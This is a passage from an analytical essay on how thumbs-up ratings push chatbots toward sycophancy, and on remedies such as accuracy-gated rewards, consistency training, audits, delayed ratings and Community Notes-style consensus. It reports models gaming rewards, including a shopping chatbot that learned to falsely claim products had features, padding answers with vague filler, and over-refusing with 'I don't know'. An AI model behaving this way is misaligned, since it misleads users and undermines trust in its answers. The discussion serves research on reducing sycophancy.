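OpenAI later tested for other problems that its April review had left out. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, introduced tests of emotional reliance, a research area that had not been part of the release process in May. Language models grade the responses in these tests, so the results depend partly on how well those models detect unhealthy reliance.

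GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions, but some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competition yet. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The complaints fit Naveed and Fain's finding that people are less satisfied with a chatbot that puts accuracy before agreement. A company that treats such complaints only as a product fault will be tempted to make the chatbot more agreeable again.

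OpenAI let customers choose from several personalities, including "candid" and "friendly". This could satisfy people who missed the warmer chatbot without changing the facts it gives them, as long as the friendly personality corrects mistakes as often as the candid one.

OpenAI draws a similar line between style and substance in its current Model Spec, which it announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed style rules, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. It kept a stronger default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

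Under this rule, the model can write a scene for a novelist in which a scientist unlocks the unused 90% of the brain. But if a user sincerely asks how to unlock the other 90%, the model should explain, in whatever tone the user prefers, that there is no unused 90%.

Other parts of the Spec require more judgment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI wants the model to understand what people really want, not just follow their words, using context such as past chats and memories. The same memories can reveal which answer would please a user. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also criticises one that decides privately what someone really wants, because this can become paternalistic. The model should instead consider how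 the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and leave the decision to them.

This works well for personal choices, such as whether to send an angry email. But the answer to a factual question does not depend on the user's wishes, so the model can leave users free to disagree without presenting the evidence as evenly balanced.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and offer little help with difficult cases. One difficult case would be a user who rejects a correct explanation, offers a plausible but mistaken reason, and has shown in earlier chats that they dislike being contradicted. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway because users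 in its A/B test liked it.

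## Using the ratings without rewarding popular errors

To learn from thumbs ratings without teaching its chatbot popular errors, a company has to change what the ratings reward or how it interprets them.

### Counting approval only after an accuracy check

The simplest safeguard is to leave ratings out of the reward when a prompt asks about facts, and use them only for things like tone. But many requests involve both. Someone who wants a polite letter to a landlord about a deposit also needs it to state the law correctly. For these requests, the company can check the answer's facts first and count a thumbs-up only if the answer passes.

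The hard condition is stricter than giving accuracy a large weight. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, one of them about a popular myth. The table compares three versions of the answer, with invented approval figures. The weighted sum gives 70% of the weight to the share of correct claims and 30% to approval. Under the hard condition, an answer scores 0 if any claim is wrong, and 1 plus its approval if all are correct.

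| Answer | Claims correct | Approval | Weighted sum | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the myth bluntly | 100% | 40% | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| Corrects the myth tactfully | 100% | 60% | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Repeats the myth | 90% | 100% | 0.93 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours the myth because one error in ten lowers the score by only 0.07. The blunt correction would beat it only if approval had less than a seventh of the weight. Under the hard condition, approval can't make up for a false answer, but the ratings still favour tactful corrections over blunt ones. Han and colleagues suggested a similar condition for heart ratings, based on helpfulness, though an answer can look helpful and still be false.

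Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested an all-or-nothing accuracy reward that used no user ratings. They took WildChat prompts that called for checkable facts and collected web pages about each one. During training, a second language model compared each answer with relevant passages from those pages. An answer earned 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, alongside two other rewards.

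| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, as judged by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims that the sources support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Rewarding overall quality made long answers less accurate. Partial credit reduced errors, but the model also learned to earn it with irrelevant facts and vague, safe statements, and its chat score fell. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model's biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to about 14. Most of the dropped claims were wrong, so the average number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6).

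Such a reward can also make a chatbot too cautious. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1, while a guess with probability *p* of being right earns only *p* on average. Only the constraint that holds the model close to its starting point keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues loosened that constraint, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. *KnowRL* (2025) gives a correct final answer 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Guessing then earns more on average than refusing when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or when *p* is above two-thirds.

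Adding approval would change that threshold. Participants in a study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues often preferred an invented answer to an admission of ignorance. Suppose users approve of 90% of guesses and 10% of admissions. Under the hard condition in the first table, a guess earns 1.9*p* and an admission earns 1.1, so guessing earns more whenever *p* is above 58%. Deducting a point for wrong answers would raise the threshold to 72%.

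The check also depends on its sources. Chen and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages, so their results apply to fairly well-documented subjects. An obscure mistake about a tax rule could pass because no page contradicts it.

### Training the model not to give way

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer when a user disagrees. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one way to train against this. The researchers ask the model a plain question and record its answer, then train it to answer the same way when the user says they prefer a wrong option.

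Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a reward that needs no correct answers and no human ratings. The model answers the same question many times and each time predicts how its answers will divide. An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share of answers / predicted share)

Suppose a user insists on the brain myth. The model predicts that 75% of its answers will agree and 25% will correct the user, but the actual shares are 60% and 40%. Correcting the user scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and agreeing scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions.

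When the model was under pressure on true-or-false questions, this training reduced how often it changed its answer, from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues got results comparable to those of two methods that train on correct answers, but used considerably more computing power. Their reward brings out what the model already treats as true, so it cannot remove an error that the model shares with its users.

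A company could also keep the ratings and subtract a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the earlier example with β at 0.2, a penalty of 0.44 would cancel the myth's reward advantage and keep the chatbot's accuracy at 90% instead of letting it fall to 50%.

To apply the penalty, the company must already know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when the chatbot agrees with them. A chatbot can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention, and training could teach it to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty.

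### Checking liked and disliked answers against sources

A company can do all this without knowing whether its own users reward errors. To find out, it can draw a random sample of rated answers, check them against sources, and count likes and dislikes separately for correct and incorrect answers. The table gives invented results for 1,000 rated answers from each of two chatbot versions.

| | Old version | New version |
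|---|---|---|
| Correct and liked | 680 | 700 |
| Correct and disliked | 170 | 60 |
| Incorrect and liked | 60 | 190 |
| Incorrect and disliked | 90 | 50 |
| **Positivity rate** | 74% | 89% |
| **Share correct** | 85% | 76% |

The new version has a clearly higher positivity rate than the old one, but three times as many of its answers are both wrong and liked. Users approved of 80% of the old version's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, a ratio of 2. For the new version, they approved of 92% and 79%, a ratio of about 1.2, so approval is now much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Under the launch rules OpenAI adopted in May 2025, a result like this could block a release.

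Reviewers can tactfully reword some of the correct answers that users disliked and see whether approval rises. If it does, the tone was at least part of the problem, and the company can fix that without changing the facts.

An audit like this only measures the distortion, and it needs a large sample. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 errors, and the estimated share of those errors that users liked has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The company could check more answers on subjects with known misconceptions. It should also check some unrated answers, because an error that nobody noticed may have received no rating.

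Audits like this can't detect some false beliefs. The most common distortions in Anthropic's study of Claude concerned what other people were thinking or feeling, and a fact-checker can't use a reference work to determine, for example, whether a user's partner is a narcissist.

### Correcting for who clicks

To correct for self-selection, a company can weight each rating by the inverse of the chance that such a user would click. If *U* and *D* are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, *u* is the chance that a satisfied user clicks and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied one does, then

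estimated approval = (*U*/*u*) / (*U*/*u* + *D*/*d*)

In the earlier example, 1,000 users read an answer about a myth that 200 of them believed and 800 had no view on. With *u* at 0.5% and *d* at 3%, each thumbs-up represents 200 users and each thumbs-down represents about 33.

| Answer | Ratings | Uncorrected approval | Corrected approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 up, 6 down | 40% | 800 / (800 + 200) = 80% |
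| False | 5 up, 0 down | 100% | 1,000 / (1,000 + 0) = 100% |

The correction recovers the average opinion of everyone who read the answer, but in this case the average opinion favours the error.

Even that requires good estimates of the click rates. If satisfied users really clicked 1% of the time, the same ratings would imply 67% approval for the correct answer, not 80%. A company could estimate the rates by surveying a random sample of users and comparing their replies with the voluntary ratings, but some people would ignore the survey. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, weighted their surveys of Twitter users to allow for people who did not respond, and trimmed extreme weights, which make estimates less stable. But weighting cannot recover the views of a group that never clicks.

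Reweighting is more useful after another check has shown that the answers are accurate. A company choosing between a long and a short explanation of the same fact wants to know what users think on average, including those who rarely click.

### Asking again later

Users who cannot judge an answer when they read it may be able to judge it once they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. Each shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. During training, a larger language model played the shoppers. It rated one version of the chatbot straight after each conversation, and the other only after learning whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

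The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored the true value of each decision on a scale from −1 for buying a product without the required feature, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
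| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between the version trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on later ratings. The version trained on later ratings also did better outside shopping, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effect on a separate sycophancy test was small, with the score falling from 0.685 to 0.667.

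Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences during training, so nobody had to make a bad purchase or wait for a delivery. They showed mathematically that this can work even with an imperfect simulation, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Later ratings would not help with claims like the brain myth, because believing them has no consequences that would expose the error. They could even make things worse when a user's experience is misleading. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice and then recovers may rate the bad advice more highly than before.

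For such claims, the company could show users the evidence before asking for a rating. People's impressions of right and wrong answers differed sharply once Warren and colleagues told them which were correct. But the company would already need to know the right answer, so the rating would measure how well the chatbot explained a claim rather than whether the claim was true.

### Treating complaints as leads

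When users say an answer is inaccurate, the company can group the complaints that dispute the same statement and check that statement against sources before changing any reward. If the users are right, it can correct the training data and add the question to its tests. If they are wrong, the answer keeps its reward, and the company has learned about a misconception that its chatbot should explain better.

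Reviewers can use the number of complaints to choose which claims to check first, but they should not use it to decide which claims are true. If only three users report that a library has closed, they may still be right, and a reviewer can confirm it on the library's website. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false even if three hundred users insist on it.

Written comments contain enough detail for this, but some reflect personal taste. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to screen out such comments, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the decisions in a sample.

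That step does not replace fact-checking, because a mistaken complaint can also concern everyone who asks the question. Excluding unreliable users, as Ju and colleagues did with trolls, would not help much either, because an otherwise reliable person can be sincerely wrong about one thing.

Comments take more effort than a click, so a company will get fewer of them, and they too reveal only errors that somebody noticed.

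### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses ratings differently in Community Notes, a programme first called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Under a simple vote, the larger political camp could publish whatever suited it. The Community Notes algorithm instead favours notes that appeal to raters with different viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues describe how it predicts each rating:

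predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The algorithm infers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, from past ratings. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint and leniency. In the original version, a note counted as helpful if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

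Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 the other. One note appeals to 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, and a second appeals to 70% of each. The first note wins a simple vote by 82% to 70%. If the algorithm places the groups at equal distances on either side of zero, the first note's appeal apart from viewpoint is 50%, halfway between 90% and 10%, while the second's is still 70%.

In one survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen in this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen because at least 84% of raters called them helpful. In a later survey of the algorithm's choices, the reduction was 26%. People who saw notes during normal use of Twitter were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes attached.

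However, agreement between opposing camps is good evidence only when the camps would not make the same mistake. The brain myth has nothing to do with politics, so people on both sides could believe it and rate a note repeating it as helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that a language model trained to earn high scores could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody.

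The method can also reject good notes. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that only 18% of human-written notes reached "helpful" status. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the method suppressed more than 80% of helpful notes when raters varied widely in leniency. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some notes lose their status after X displays them, partly because people with opposing views then rate them. A correct answer about vaccines might never reach the threshold, so a company should not treat a low score as evidence that an answer is false.

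Chatbots present a further difficulty because usually only one person sees each answer. The algorithm needs several people to rate the same note, and each of them to rate many notes. Wojcik and colleagues excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. A single rating cannot show whether an answer has broad appeal or just suits that user. A company would also have to link each person's ratings over time, which would be hard if it separates feedback from users' identities, as Anthropic says it does.

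A company could pool the ratings of different answers that make the same claim, although the answers would also differ in tone and length. Li and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict how various kinds of rater would judge a text, then using those predictions to calculate the text's broad appeal. The company would not need to show the same answer to many users, but it would still need a set of texts that many people had rated to train the reward model.

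*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another solution, X's Collaborative Notes. A language model drafts a note, and automated checks reject drafts that score low on measures such as estimated accuracy. People then rate the published draft and can suggest changes. The system needs at least five ratings to score the note. A chatbot company could similarly show a varied panel one carefully checked answer to each common question, but it could not do this for every private conversation.

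### Whose judgment the company uses

A company that overrides its users' ratings on factual questions replaces their judgment with its own. It chooses the sources, instructs the checker and decides which questions count as factual. Many people would not trust it to do this fairly. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. A mistake in the company's check could also affect everyone who asks the question, while other users' ratings dilute one user's mistaken rating.

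But the company can reward taste and fact separately, so it does not have to override users on everything. Users can still decide how formal, long or cheerful an answer should be, and they know better than any checker whether it suited them. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) show in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that training can use separate rewards in this way. They rewarded models separately for qualities such as resisting pressure and following the evidence in the prompt, and added a reward for correctness only in mathematics and physics. On a test where users suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points, although the training had not included prompts of that kind.

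Mathematics and physics are easy cases, but many questions combine facts with values. Evidence can partly answer whether a four-day week reduces output, but not whether it is worth having. Where good sources disagree, an accuracy check can require answers to describe the disagreement correctly, and the company can use users' ratings to choose among those that pass. Users also need a way to challenge the check. If someone objects to an answer and supplies a credible source, the company should review both the answer and the result of the accuracy check.
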